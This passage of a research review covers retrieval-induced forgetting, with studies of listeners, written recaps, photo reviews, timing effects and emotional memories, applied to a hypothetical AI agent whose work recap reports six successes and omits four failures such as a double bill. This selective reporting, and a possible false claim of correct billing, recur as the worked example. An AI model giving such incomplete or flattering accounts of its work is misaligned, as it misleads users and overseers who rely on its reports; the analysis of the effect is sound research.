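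Sharing a group with the speaker can make listeners more prone to retrieval-induced forgetting. For *Social identity and socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting* (2015), Coman and Hirst had Princeton students read about a study-abroad programme and then listen to a recorded speaker recall parts of it. The students showed the forgetting when they believed the speaker went to Princeton, but not when they believed the speaker went to Yale. In a second experiment, the researchers first led Princeton students to think of themselves simply as students, and these listeners showed the forgetting whichever university they believed the speaker attended.

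*Building a collective memory* (Hirst and Coman, 2018) describes a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After a speech by the King of Belgium, French-speaking Belgians forgot related matters that he had left out, while Dutch-speaking Belgians did not. Hirst and Coman presume that the Dutch speakers regarded the King as an outsider. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed the speech, so the Princeton experiments are better evidence for the effect of group membership.

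Drost-Lopez and Coman tried to change how American listeners felt about a speaker without changing the speaker's group. Their 64 first listeners read about four Peace Corps volunteers and then heard a radio interview covering some of the volunteers' projects. For half of the listeners, the host introduced American actions abroad as helpful, and for the other half, as harmful interference. After the favourable introduction, listeners recalled 42% of the unpractised related projects and 54% of the baseline projects, a reliable loss of 12 points. After the critical one, they recalled 34% and 41%, a loss of 7 points that was not reliable. This fits the idea that people recall along with speakers they feel close to, but finding a reliable loss in only one group does not show that the introductions had different effects.

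Distrust and fellow feeling both increase forgetting, possibly because people have different motives for going over the past with others. Hirst and Coman distinguish between wanting to get the facts right and wanting to build a relationship. A listener may recall silently to check a speaker they distrust or to feel closer to a friendly one. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes forgetting hard to predict when the motives conflict, as they would with a trusted friend whose account the listener sees no need to check.

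High stakes can also increase the effect. *Infectious Cognition* (2015), a study of memory for medical information, found that listeners forgot more when the risk was high than when it was low. Their memory for the information they heard again improved equally in both conditions.

A listener can also have a reason to recall what the speaker leaves out. Hirst and Coman describe an experiment in which Americans read about atrocities by soldiers in Iraq, along with justifications for them. The participants then heard an account of some of the atrocities without the justifications. They forgot the justifications for those atrocities when the soldiers were Iraqi, but not when they were American. Hirst and Coman argue that the American soldiers' actions threatened the participants' view of their own group, so they recalled the missing justifications. By the same reasoning, a user who had to apologise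 to the customer billed twice might think of that mistake while reading about the agent's successes, even if the agent didn't mention it.

It is unclear which of these human speakers an AI agent most resembles. Users may treat it as the expert on its own work, since it has a record of every step, and few are likely to see it as a member of their group. Both perceptions would tend to reduce silent recall and therefore forgetting. But the user in the ten-task case already knows of four failures and has good reason to doubt the agent. That user might check the recap closely and so become more likely to forget the failures it omits. Even a close check of the six reported successes would not lead directly to the double bill, because the user would need to ask what is missing.

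Greater trust could reduce this forgetting but also make users more likely to accept the agent's errors. For example, a trusting user may come to remember the billing as a success if the agent writes that it billed every customer correctly. An agent that only leaves out the double bill gives the user no false statement to accept.

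## Whether a written recap has the same effect

Most listeners in these experiments heard a person speak. An agent's recap is usually text, and the user usually reads it alone. The recap also gives the successes in full, so the user may merely restudy them or may covertly retrieve them from memory.

### Reading a partner's answers on a screen

The first experiment by Chen and colleagues, from July 2026, compares these two kinds of reading more directly than most. Each of 28 university students did three tasks, and began each one by learning pairs such as "animals–mouse" for five seconds per pair. In the recall task, students silently completed words from cues such as "animals–tig_". In the partner task, another person in the room had supposedly completed the words at a second computer. The students watched the finished pairs appear on their own screen and pressed a key to show whether they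 had studied each word. In the restudy task, they saw the pairs again and simply pressed the key indicated on the screen. Each pair appeared six times. After five minutes of arithmetic, the students saw the category names and recalled aloud as many words as they could.

Chen and colleagues chose the words to encourage competition. The practised words were only loosely linked to their category, while the words left out were closely linked to it. Each kind therefore needs its own baseline. The table gives both baselines as percentages of words recalled.

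| Task | Practised words | Baseline for practised words | Unpractised related words | Baseline for unpractised related words | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72 | 31 | 16 | 44 | 28 |
| Partner's answers | 60 | 27 | 23 | 39 | 16 |
| Restudy | 58 | 37 | 29 | 29 | 0 |

Watching the partner's answers lowered students' recall of the omitted words by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 25), slightly more than half the loss that occurred after they recalled words themselves. Restudy caused no reliable forgetting (p = .470). In a second experiment, 28 other students did only the partner task and again showed a loss the same day, but not the next day.

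The restudy result is less secure than it looks because its baseline was unusually low. The students had practised nothing from the baseline categories, so they should have recalled those words about equally well in every task. In the recall and partner tasks, they remembered closely linked baseline words 12 or 13 points better than loosely linked ones, but in the restudy task they remembered the closely linked ones 8 points worse. Against the partner task's 39% baseline, the same 29% recall of the words left out would have counted as a loss of 10 points. The 17 samples that Murayama and colleagues pooled are better evidence that restudy does little harm.

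It is also unclear what made the partner task different from restudy. The students believed that someone else had just recalled the words, but they also had to decide whether they remembered each word themselves. Chen and colleagues emphasise the social side and accept that the two tasks overlap a good deal. The memory judgement seems at least as likely a cause, since it resembles the accuracy task that produced forgetting in listeners in earlier research.

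Recordings of brain activity give mixed evidence of silent recall in the partner task. Chen and colleagues treat one early signal, the P2, as a sign of silent recall, and it was stronger in the partner task than in restudy. But it was not reliably stronger when students completed words themselves, when they were most clearly trying to recall. A later signal, the FN400, differed between the students' own recall and restudy, but not between the partner task and restudy.

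If the forgetting depends on making a judgement, a recap that asks the user to confirm each completed task could cause more forgetting than one that asks for nothing. Even then, the user would normally see the recap once, not six times.

### Whether the speaker has to be present

Chen and colleagues put the partner in the same room partly because of an earlier result. *Socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting in a naturalistic collaborative retrieval situation* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) tested 116 volunteers as both speakers and listeners. Some listened to a speaker in person, and others to an audio recording. Speakers forgot related items in both conditions, but listeners did so only when the speaker was present. If that holds generally, reading a recap alone should not make a user forget anything.

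Zhu and Zhang (2021), in *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?*, found similar forgetting whether the speaker was live or filmed. Their 62 participants studied 60 category-word pairs for two seconds each. Half then sat opposite an assistant who went through some of the words, while the other half sat alone and watched a film of an assistant doing the same to the camera. Both groups were told to look the speaker in the eye and listen carefully. Those with the live speaker later recalled 35% of the unpractised related words and 50% of the baseline words, compared with 35% and 52% for those with the filmed speaker.

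Participants rated the live speaker as more present than the filmed one, with averages of 20 and 13 on a scale from 4 to 28. Memory for the practised words also improved more with the live speaker, by 39 points over baseline compared with 27 for the filmed one. But participants who felt the speaker was more present did not reliably forget more of what the speaker left out. The speaker's presence seems to have helped people remember what they heard without affecting how much they forgot of the rest.

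Instructions alone do not easily explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues told listeners to monitor a recording's accuracy, an instruction that had produced forgetting in earlier studies. The listeners may have followed it less carefully with nobody there to notice, but that is a guess. Zhu and Zhang think their film produced forgetting where the audio recording had not because of eye contact, or simply the sight of a human figure. However, they did not test a film without eye contact, and a filmed speaker cannot look back at the viewer.

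The study that found no effect from a recording was the larger of the two, so sample size does not obviously explain the different results either. The small groups matter more for the claim that film and live speech had equal effects. The averages and spreads that Zhu and Zhang report give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 7 points less forgetting with the film to about 12 points more. The film clearly caused forgetting, but these data cannot show that it caused the same amount as live speech.

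Other experiments also make it unlikely that the speaker has to be present for listeners to forget what was left out. The Princeton students who forgot what a fellow student left out were listening to a recording, although Zhu and Zhang note that they also saw the speaker's photograph. *Infectious Cognition*, which found more forgetting when medical risks were high, was an online study of 460 adults, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Selective Media Coverage May Cause Us to Forget Certain Health Facts*. Zhang and colleagues' result still shows that playing listeners a recording and telling them to check it does not always make them forget.

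### Selective tweets

A written recap also lacks the speaker's voice and face. Bilgin and Wang (2022), in *Remembering and forgetting information about the COVID-19 vaccine on Twitter*, gave people arguments for and against vaccination in four categories: science, children, religion and morality. They then had participants read tweets that repeated half of the arguments from two of the categories. On a later memory test, participants remembered the repeated arguments best and the other arguments from those two categories worst. Their memory for arguments from the two categories not covered by the tweets fell in between. Bilgin and Wang found this pattern in 119 young adults and again in 92 people from the wider community, regardless of whether the arguments favoured vaccination or how much the reader supported it.

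The tweets are closer to a recap than the word experiments, because they gave each argument in full and readers did not have to complete anything or listen to anyone. Coman, Coman and Hirst (2013), in *Memory Accessibility and Medical Decision-Making for Significant Others*, also found forgetting after people read a one-sided medical pamphlet. Written accounts can therefore cause the effect, at least in the laboratory.

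However, arguments about vaccines may hold a reader's attention better than an agent's recap would. Someone who reads that vaccination is a moral duty is likely to agree or disagree, and may think back to the arguments they read earlier. That could cause forgetting through either covert retrieval or blocking. A recap line such as "Imported 412 invoices" gives the user much less to react to.

Stone and Wang (2018), in *From Conversations to Digital Communication*, similarly distinguish people who post on social media from people who read the posts. Someone who posts about a past event presumably has to recall it, but a reader may or may not. They add that online replies can lack the immediacy of conversation. The slower pace could reduce forgetting in a user reading a recap, because it leaves time to search memory more broadly.

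None of these experiments used an AI agent as the source. In the partner task, the students believed that another student had typed the answers. Zhu and Zhang cite research in which people went along with a virtual partner's answers on memory tests, but accepting a source's answers is different from forgetting what it left out. Researchers could test whether belief in a human partner matters by repeating the partner task and telling half the students that a computer program had completed the words. If those students forgot as much as the others, the belief would not be necessary for the effect.

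### Reviewing photographs of some events

Words and arguments are still quite different from a user's experience of work done for them. Researchers have come closer to that experience by having people take part in a series of events and then showing them photographs of only some of those events.

The early results were weak. Koutstaal, Schacter and colleagues (1998) had people watch a video of everyday events in an office and a park, then review half of the events through photographs or short written descriptions. They encouraged people looking at the photographs to think of their own memory of each scene. The review clearly improved memory for the events it covered. In one experiment, memory for the remaining events was reliably worse among people who reviewed photographs than among people with no review, but only on one of several measures. A second experiment found no loss.

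The researchers suspected that a single viewing was too little and that using two settings had reduced competition between the events. They changed both in a follow-up, *Facilitation and impairment of event memory produced by photograph review* (Koutstaal, Schacter and colleagues, 1999). In one room, 24 younger and 24 older adults carried out 36 small activities, such as tracing a boomerang or hammering a nail into a block of wood. Two days later, half of them looked three times at photographs of actors doing 18 of the activities. For each activity, they tried to remember what they had done, what the experimenter had said and how the objects had felt. The others copied line drawings. Twenty minutes after the last session, everyone wrote down all the activities they could remember.

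People who had seen the photographs recalled 81% of the reviewed activities but only 34% of the rest. Those who had reviewed nothing recalled 52%. Seeing the photographs therefore lowered recall of the activities they left out by about 18 points, and the drop was similar in younger and older adults. This baseline comes from different people rather than a different set of events, but a company would make the same comparison if it sent recaps to half its users and none to the others.

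The activities had little in common except the session in which people did them, much as an agent's tasks may share only a project. But in a second experiment, Koutstaal and colleagues found no loss when people had a specific cue for each activity or only had to recognise it. The loss in free recall therefore seems to have come largely from difficulty retrieving the memories without help.

Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, studied something even closer to a recap, a review of photographs at the end of the day. In one experiment, students toured a university campus and learned a comment about each of six objects at eight locations. Forty of them then saw photographs of half the objects from four of the locations, and had to name each object from its first two letters and recall its comment. On a test about 15 minutes later, they recalled 80% of the reviewed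 objects and 60% of the objects from the four locations they had not reviewed. They recalled 53% of the unreviewed objects from the reviewed locations, 7 points less than from the locations with no review.

In another experiment, 40 students chose and photographed objects to fit categories such as "something orange", and reviewed some of the pictures at least two hours later. The loss was larger, even though the students had chosen the objects themselves. They recalled 51% of the objects left out of the review, against a baseline of 66%.

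Cinel and colleagues then used word lists and found that forgetting increased when people practised a larger share of a category, but not when they practised each word six times instead of three. When people practised one word out of six, the loss for the rest was 4 points, which was not reliable. The loss was 6 points when they practised three words and 20 when they practised five. On this evidence, a task left out of a recap would be at more risk of being forgotten if the recap listed nine tasks out of ten than if it listed only two. However, the people in these experiments had to recall each item they practised, and reading a recap does not require that.

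Sharing a photograph online can take less effort. In *Sharing photographs on social media enhances recollection of photograph related details* (Vasquez, Dockery and colleagues, 2025), 58 students studied captioned stock photographs and posted a few of them on Instagram the next day. Another 39 students kept a photo diary for six days and then posted some of their own pictures on Facebook. Sharing helped the students remember details of the pictures they posted, but it did not measurably increase forgetting of related, unposted pictures in either group. The Instagram group recognised 63% of the unposted pictures whether or not they had posted others from the same category.

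The students may have posted the pictures without thinking back to them. But they also saw each photograph during the tests before being asked for details, and such cues had removed the loss in the second experiment on activities. About half of the people who signed up dropped out or did not meet the requirements, which makes the result even less certain.

Earlier reports from the same research group conflict with the 2025 Facebook results. Stone and Wang describe preliminary signs of forgetting in an unpublished Instagram experiment, and Vasquez and Stone (2020) reported forgetting in a conference poster, *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting for Details Associated with Posted and Unposted Information on Facebook*. The poster may have used early data from the Facebook study, so the fuller 2025 results deserve more weight.

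### A recap beside the rating form

In all these studies, people had put the selective material away before the memory test. A product might instead show the recap and the rating form on the same page. The recap could then affect recall through part-list cuing, in which seeing some items from a list during a test makes the remaining items harder to recall.

The search model from the dispute over blocking gives one possible reason. Suppose each of the ten tasks is linked to the project with a strength of 1. A search of memory then finds one of the four failures 40% of the time. If having the six successes in view raises the strength of each to 3, the total strength rises from 10 to 22. The user then thinks more often of the tasks already on the page, and a search finds a failure only 18% of the time (4 in 22).

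Unlike retrieval-induced forgetting, part-list cuing needs no practice between the events and the test, because the items shown during the test interfere with recall of the others. If this interference is the only cause of the loss, putting the rating form on a separate page from the recap should help. It would help less if reading the recap had already made the failures harder to recall.

Displayed items can also improve recall. In their review of earlier work, Koutstaal and colleagues explain that cues help when they remind people of a whole category they would otherwise have missed. Adding more cues from the same category can then make its other members harder to recall. If an agent has worked on a dozen projects for a user over a year, a form that names one task from each could remind the user of a forgotten project, including what went wrong in it. A form that lists six successes from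 a single project is more likely to make that project's other tasks harder to recall.

An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some users the recap a few minutes before the form, some only beside the form, some at both times and some not at all. Each user would list the agent's mistakes before giving a rating. If users listed fewer mistakes only when the recap was in view, part-list cuing would be the more likely explanation. If those who had read it earlier also listed fewer, some of the loss in recall would have continued after the recap was out of view.

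## How timing weakens or reverses the effect

A user may read a recap minutes or a week after the agent finishes, and may rate the agent immediately or at the end of the month. The lag is the time from the original events to the recap, and the delay is the time from the recap to the memory test or rating. A longer delay usually weakens the forgetting. A longer lag can reverse the effect, so that recalling some events helps people recall the ones they left out, which is called retrieval-induced enhancement.

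The tasks in one recap can have very different lags. Suppose the move to the new records system takes three days and the recap arrives ten minutes after the agent finishes. If the agent lost the folder of contracts on the first morning and billed the customer twice just before finishing, the lag is three days for the folder but only minutes for the double billing.

### From forgetting to enhancement in twenty minutes

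Kriechbaum and Bäuml (2023), in *The critical importance of timing of retrieval practice*, varied the lag while keeping the delay at two minutes. In their first experiment, 224 students studied 15 unrelated nouns, then worked on puzzles for 2, 8, 14 or 20 minutes. Half then practised recalling ten of the words, twice each, from their first two letters, while the other half put numbers in order. At the test, everyone saw the first letter of each word, and those who had practised had to recall the five unpractised words first. Because the words did not belong to categories, the baseline was recall by the students who had practised nothing.

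A second experiment used different words and puzzles. The table shows by how many percentage points practice raised or lowered recall of the unpractised words.

| Lag | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | −26 | −16 |
| 8 minutes | +7 (not reliable) | not tested |
| 11 minutes | not tested | −2 (not reliable) |
| 14 minutes | −1 (not reliable) | not tested |
| 20 minutes | +22 | +25 |

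Practice after two minutes made students forget the other words, but practice after 20 minutes helped students remember them. In the second experiment, the 20-minute group recalled the unpractised words about as well as students who took the test soon after studying, so practice had undone the forgetting of the previous 20 minutes. The results in between are less precise. Each group had only 28 students, so the data are compatible with either a loss or a gain of ten points at 11 minutes.

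A third experiment used lags of two hours, two days and seven days. Practice improved recall of the unpractised words by similar amounts at all three lags. After two hours, it brought recall back to about its original level. After a week, students who had practised still recalled more than those who had not, but about 21 points less than students tested soon after studying.

The turning point won't always come between 14 and 20 minutes. Kriechbaum and Bäuml expect it to come later when the words compete more strongly, and earlier when people daydream during the lag, which makes their thoughts drift further from the original list. Wallner and Bäuml found enhancement after only ten minutes in an experiment that included daydreaming.

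### Context retrieval

The usual explanation for the enhancement is context retrieval. Suppose the agent imported the invoices and billed a customer twice on Tuesday morning, while the user was rushing to prepare for a call. The user's memory links both events to that morning's surroundings, mood and thoughts. By Friday all of these have changed, so little in the user's present situation brings Tuesday's events to mind. Reading about the import may remind the user of that morning, which can then bring back other events from it, including the double bill.

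A few minutes after the events, the user would still be in much the same frame of mind, so going back to the original context would help little. Inhibition and blocking would still operate, and the overall result would be forgetting. The benefit of going back to the original context grows with the delay until it outweighs inhibition and blocking. Bäuml and Kliegl add that competition between memories may also weaken with time.

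Jonker and colleagues propose that context causes forgetting because the final test makes people think back to the practice session. In context retrieval, practice instead makes people think back to the original events.

Bäuml and Kliegl describe three experiments by Bäuml and Trißl (2022) on how complete this restoration is and how long it lasts. People studied word lists or a prose passage and recalled part of the material between 30 minutes and three hours later. In one experiment, according to *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format*, they practised ten of 15 unrelated words twice each. After every delay, practice restored recall of the unpractised material to nearly its level shortly after study. People then forgot that material about as fast as they had after first studying it, but forgot the practised material much more slowly.

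Enhancement can also occur when people restudy some items instead of recalling them. Trißl and Bäuml (2022), in *Selective restudy can reset recall of forgotten information*, had students restudy ten of 15 words. Students who restudied ten minutes after first seeing the list recalled 66% of the other five words, compared with 52% among students who restudied nothing. With a lag of 30 minutes, the figures were 64% and 47%. By contrast, restudy soon after learning usually leaves memory for the other items unchanged.

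After a long lag, just reading a recap might help a user remember the failures it omits. Bäuml and Kliegl report that recall helps more than restudy after lags of 30 minutes and 48 hours, and that difficult recall helps more than easy recall. A user who works harder to recall the successes could therefore forget more of the failures after a short lag but remember more of them after a long one.

All of these lag experiments come from Bäuml's group at the University of Regensburg, and most used short lists of unrelated nouns. Their agreement is good evidence that the reversal is real under those conditions, but weaker evidence about tasks in the same project.

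### When an incomplete account helps a listener

Abel and Bäuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, found the same reversal in listeners. Each of their three experiments tested 128 students in pairs, and both students in a pair studied the same 15 unrelated words. In half of the pairs, the speaker recalled ten of the words aloud while the listener checked them for accuracy, and then the listener tried to recall the other five. In the remaining pairs, which provided the baseline, the speaker tried to recall those five words before anyone had recalled anything else.

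The third experiment compared a lag of about three minutes with one of 24 hours. The other two kept the lag short but used other methods to try to separate some students from the original context. In one, these students were told to forget the list and concentrate on a second one. In the other, they imagined their childhood home and sketched it.

| Condition | Baseline recall (%) | Listener's recall (%) | Difference in points |
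|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remember the list | 35.6 | 16.3 | −19.3 |
| Instruction to forget the list | 17.5 | 27.5 | +10.0 |
| Counting backwards | 40.6 | 26.9 | −13.7 |
| Imagining the childhood home | 23.8 | 38.1 | +14.3 |
| Three-minute lag | 39.4 | 24.4 | −15.0 |
| 24-hour lag | 21.9 | 36.3 | +14.4 |

All six differences were statistically reliable. Hearing the speaker recall some words made listeners worse at recalling the rest soon after study, but better a day later. Abel and Bäuml conclude that a speaker's silence can sometimes help a listener's memory. But the help came from hearing the ten words the speaker did recall, and hearing all 15 would presumably have helped more. Similarly, a recap that names only successes might remind a user of some failures, but naming the failures would do so much more reliably.

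Abel and Bäuml's experiment with the childhood home is hard to reconcile with one by Jonker and colleagues, in which students did a similar task, restudied some words and forgot related ones. Neither study seems to have an obvious flaw. The results may differ because Jonker and colleagues grouped their words into categories, while Abel and Bäuml used unrelated words that students recalled with the first letters as cues.

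### Recaps under a project's name

Category names can turn the enhancement back into forgetting. In an experiment by Wirth and Bäuml (2020), which Bäuml and Kliegl describe, people studied unrelated words and began recalling them 15 minutes later. When people had studied the words without category labels, recalling some words helped them recall the rest. Other people studied each word with a category label, as in "Bird magpie", and saw the label again when recalling the word. For them, recalling some words made the rest harder to recall.

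The proposed reason is that the label had already brought back the original context. Recalling the words could then restore little more of it, so inhibition and blocking determined the result. Wallner and Bäuml found something similar when they asked people to spend a minute remembering their thoughts and feelings from just before they studied the list. Selective recall then caused forgetting even at a lag of ten minutes.

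A recap headed with a project's name may act like a category label. If the name alone is enough to remind the user of the original work, reading about the successes might cause forgetting even days later. This is an inference from word lists, and it may not hold for a user who has seen the name every day for months and doesn't associate it with any particular morning. The name also covers all ten tasks, whereas the words in Wirth and Bäuml's lists were unrelated, so the tasks could compete more in memory, which would strengthen the forgetting for a different reason.

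The photograph reviews by Cinel and colleagues give the inference some support. Students saw pictures they had taken again under category names, which may be why they forgot objects left out of the review despite the lag of at least two hours. In a further experiment of this kind, when students reviewed five of the six objects in a category, they recalled the remaining one 55% of the time, against a baseline of 68%. When they reviewed only one of the six, they recalled 64% of the others, the same as the baseline.

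Cinel and colleagues also let students choose which of their own photographs they wanted to forget. About three hours after taking the pictures, the students reviewed some categories, looking only at the photographs they wanted to remember. They later recalled 39% of the unwanted objects in those categories, compared with 47% of those in categories they had not reviewed.

These losses may partly reflect a change in the baseline. Bäuml and Kliegl report that after a long lag, recalling words from one category can improve recall of words from another. If reviewing the orange objects reminded students of the whole morning, it could have helped them remember the striped ones too. The unreviewed orange objects would then look forgotten by comparison, even if the review had not made them harder to recall. A study of recaps could have the same problem if its only baseline was a second project from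 the same period, so it would also need a group of users who received no recap.

The experiment on small activities by Koutstaal and colleagues did have such a group, and it still found a loss after a two-day lag, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long lag leads to enhancement. The type of test may explain the discrepancy, because the loss appeared in free recall but not when people had a specific cue for each activity. Kriechbaum and Bäuml gave a cue for every word and tested the unpractised words first. They consider the effect in free recall unclear, and free recall is closer to how a user would look back on a project.

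Old personal memories also seem to be an exception. Years after the September 11 attacks, people who talked about their experiences of that day became slower to confirm related memories. Abel and Bäuml suggest that a questionnaire given before the conversations had already returned people mentally to that day. But in the experiment with listeners, participants completed the questionnaire a day before the conversation, and a one-day lag was enough to produce enhancement in Abel and Bäuml's own experiment. Abel and Bäuml propose testing their explanation by varying the time between the questionnaire and the conversation.

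### How long the forgetting lasts

When practice comes soon after learning, the forgetting is about as strong on a test 20 minutes after practice as on one a few minutes after, according to Bäuml and Kliegl. Many studies no longer find it after 24 hours. Researchers disagree about whether inhibition should be temporary, so memory theory doesn't settle which result to expect.

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which students watched a partner's answers, shows how the effect can disappear without people recovering the memories. On the first day, the students recalled 31% of the unpractised related words and 44% of the matching baseline words. The next day, they still recalled 31% of the related words, but their recall of the baseline words had fallen to 34%. The remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = .752).

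If recaps work the same way, a user who receives a recap and rates the agent the next day might recall at least as many failures as a user who never received one. Both would recall fewer failures than they could have the day before.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The same students took both tests, so the first test gave them practice at recalling words from every category. The published figures for the first day are also inconsistent, because the averages differ by 13 points but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 5 to 11.

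Cinel and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer delay. A week after the campus tour, students who had also taken an earlier test recalled 40% of the unreviewed objects from the reviewed locations and 44% of the objects from the other locations, which was not a reliable difference. They recalled 66% of the objects they had reviewed, 22 points above the 44% baseline. This benefit was about as large as on the first day, while the forgetting had faded. A user who rates an agent a week after a recap of its successes may therefore still find those successes much easier to remember, mainly because the recap strengthened the memory of them.

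Some researchers have still found the forgetting as much as a week later. Cinel and colleagues list several studies in which it lasted for days, including one on eyewitness memory and one that used slides or video. Witnessed events are closer to an agent's work than category words are, but the material alone does not seem to explain why the forgetting lasted, because the campus tour was even more realistic and its effect was gone after a week. Abel and Bäuml point out that in studies with lasting effects, such as one by Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012), practice typically came immediately after learning. These results therefore concern a short lag before practice and a long delay after it, so they do not contradict the finding that a long lag before practice can produce enhancement.

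How the memories are connected may matter more. In *Resurrected memories*, Liu and Ranganath (2021) had students learn two words with each picture of a scene and then practise recalling one of them. Separate groups took the final test after ten minutes or 24 hours, which avoids the problem of testing the same people twice. When the two words had appeared one after the other, practising one helped students remember the other at both delays. This fits context retrieval, because students had seen the words close together in time.

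The results differed when students learned the two words in separate lists, with four other lists in between. The table shows recall of the unpractised word in these cases, alongside the baseline from scenes where students had practised neither word.

| Relation between the two words | Delay | Baseline (%) | Unpractised word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related in meaning | 10 minutes | 80 | 69 |
| Related in meaning | 24 hours | 53 | 62 |
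| Unrelated | 10 minutes | 67 | 60 |
| Unrelated | 24 hours | 40 | 31 |

By the next day, a loss of 11 points for related words had become a gain of 9, while the loss for unrelated words remained. Liu and Ranganath suspected that sleep was responsible, so they ran two more experiments online, both with a 12-hour delay. One group learned the words in the morning and stayed awake until the test. The other learned them in the evening and slept. In both experiments, practice helped people remember the related words only if they had slept. It impaired memory for the unrelated words in both groups, and more so in those who had slept. The second of these experiments was a preregistered repeat with 200 students, which makes the pattern more convincing, but the two groups also learned the words and took the test at different times of day.

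By analogy, a user might forget the lost contracts on the day of the recap but remember them the next morning because they are linked to the rebuilt index. The user might still not remember the double bill, which has no link to the index.

Experiments with text also suggest that connections matter. Chan (2009) had people read passages in a coherent or a scrambled order and then answer questions about part of them. With scrambled passages, Liu and Ranganath report, people forgot related material after 20 minutes but not after 24 hours. With coherent passages, answering the questions improved memory for related material a day later. *Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation* puts this benefit at 9 to 11% and suggests it could last, because recalling one fact may also activate related facts, giving people some practice at them.

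### How long the enhancement lasts

The enhancement after a long lag probably shrinks as the delay grows. A simplified version of the curves Bäuml and Trißl fitted to their data shows why. Suppose people recall 66 × t^−0.09 percent of what they learned t minutes earlier, and that practice three hours after learning returns the unpractised items to the start of this curve.

| Delay after practice | Recall without practice (%) | Recall of unpractised items after practice (%) |
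|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 41 | 66 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 46 |
| 1 day | 34 | 34 |

The benefit disappears because forgetting is fastest at first. Practice returns the unpractised items to the steep part of the forgetting curve, while the same items without practice have already reached the flatter part. The calculation extends the curve well beyond the few hours that Bäuml and Trißl measured, so the figures for one day are only a rough guide. Bäuml and Kliegl nevertheless expect the same decline and cite a 2022 study by Wallner and colleagues in support. A recap sent after a week could have a longer-lasting benefit, because people would have forgotten more by then, but practice after a week restored only part of what people had lost.

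The table applies these results to failures that the user knew about but the recap left out. A short lag or delay is a few minutes, a long lag is at least 20 minutes, and a long delay is at least a day.

| | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Short lag** | Users recall fewer of the failures if they actively recall or check the successes. Strong evidence from words and stories, but less for written accounts. | Usually little or no forgetting remains, though it may last for failures unconnected to the successes. Mixed evidence. |
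| **Long lag** | Users may recall more of the failures. They may recall fewer if the project's name has already brought back the work, or if the successes come to mind first. Good evidence of enhancement with word lists, but conflicting results with real activities. | Probably little effect in either direction. Weak evidence, mostly extrapolated from shorter delays. |

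## Whether people forget their own unpleasant experiences this way

A user's memory of apologising to a customer for a double bill differs from a memory of the word "banana" on a study list because the event was personal and annoying, and had causes and consequences. People generally remember emotional events better than neutral ones, so such a memory might resist retrieval-induced forgetting. But inhibition acts on memories that intrude while a person is trying to recall others, and an upsetting memory may intrude more than most, which could make it more likely to be inhibited.

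### Personal memories grouped by emotion

Barnier, Hung and Conway's *Retrieval-induced forgetting of emotional and unemotional autobiographical memories* (2004) adapted the three-phase experiment to people's own lives. Participants thought of several specific events from their past for each of a set of positive, negative and neutral cue words, and chose a personal reminder for each event. For example, the reminder for a school prom that came to mind under "happy" might be "dancing". They studied these pairings, practised recalling some of the events, and then tried to recall them all. Stone and colleagues report that participants forgot unpractised events related to the practised ones, whether the events were positive, negative or neutral.

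Stone and colleagues then added a listener. In their first experiment, 48 strangers each described 30 events from their lives. On a second day they worked in pairs, and both partners studied the events that one of them, the speaker, had described. Each emotion had two main cue words, with four events under each. The speaker practised two of the events under one cue, such as "tragedy", and none under the other, such as "horrified". The "horrified" events were the baseline for the two "tragedy" events that the speaker had not practised.

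The table shows how many of their own memories the listeners recalled in this experiment and in a second one with 20 couples, who mostly recalled events they had been through together.

| Listeners | Kind of memory | Practised (%) | Baseline (%) | Unpractised related (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Positive | 77 | 59 | 46 | 13 |
| Strangers | Neutral | 77 | 68 | 41 | 27 |
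| Strangers | Negative | 87 | 73 | 45 | 28 |
| Couples | Positive | 85 | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| Couples | Neutral | 89 | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| Couples | Negative | 82 | 75 | 40 | 35 |

Losses here were largest for negative memories, but the differences between emotions were not reliable. Each row rests on only ten to twelve people, and each person had just two unpractised related memories of each kind, so forgetting one lowered that person's score by 50 points. In a third experiment, in which strangers talked freely, the order reversed, with listeners losing 37 points for their own positive memories and 15 for negative ones. People do forget unpleasant memories this way, but these results don't establish that such memories are especially vulnerable.

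In the first two experiments, listeners rated how relevant each event was to their own identity. This was enough to produce forgetting, even though they did not check the speaker's accuracy. A user may read a recap in a similar way, asking what each task reported as complete means for them without checking whether the agent did it.

### Forgetting an event or forgetting having mentioned it

Somos, Mazzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Be careful what you recall*, point out a weakness in this design. Participants have to recall the events they described to the experimenter, so they may remember an event but forget that they described it. Stone and colleagues give the example of a memory of being struck by lightning. Someone who leaves this out at the final test almost certainly remembers the lightning and has only forgotten describing it under "horrified".

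Somos and colleagues avoided the problem by staging the events. They invited students to a team-building session of 20 games, ten in one room and ten in another, without mentioning memory. Two days later, the students wrote a sentence or two about five games from one room, three times for each game. After 20 minutes of Sudoku, they listed all the games they could remember from each room. The 32 students in the analysis recalled a smaller share of the remaining five games from the room they had written about than of the ten games from the other room.

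The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .04), and a student can list a game's name without remembering much about playing it. The games also weren't unpleasant. Still, the students took part without trying to memorise anything, which is also how a user experiences an agent's work. The forgetting appeared despite the two-day lag, perhaps because the room's name had already reminded the students of the original session, as category labels seem to remind people of the session in which they studied words.

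### Neutral reminders and unpleasant memories

In the experiments by Barnier, Stone and their colleagues, the events people practised recalling had the same emotional tone as the ones they left out, so they recalled one tragedy and forgot another. A recap of successes would have to make the user forget failures, which are usually more unpleasant. *Can one emotional memory inhibit another?* (Brau, Faul and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned experiment on whether recalling memories of one emotional tone can suppress memories of another.

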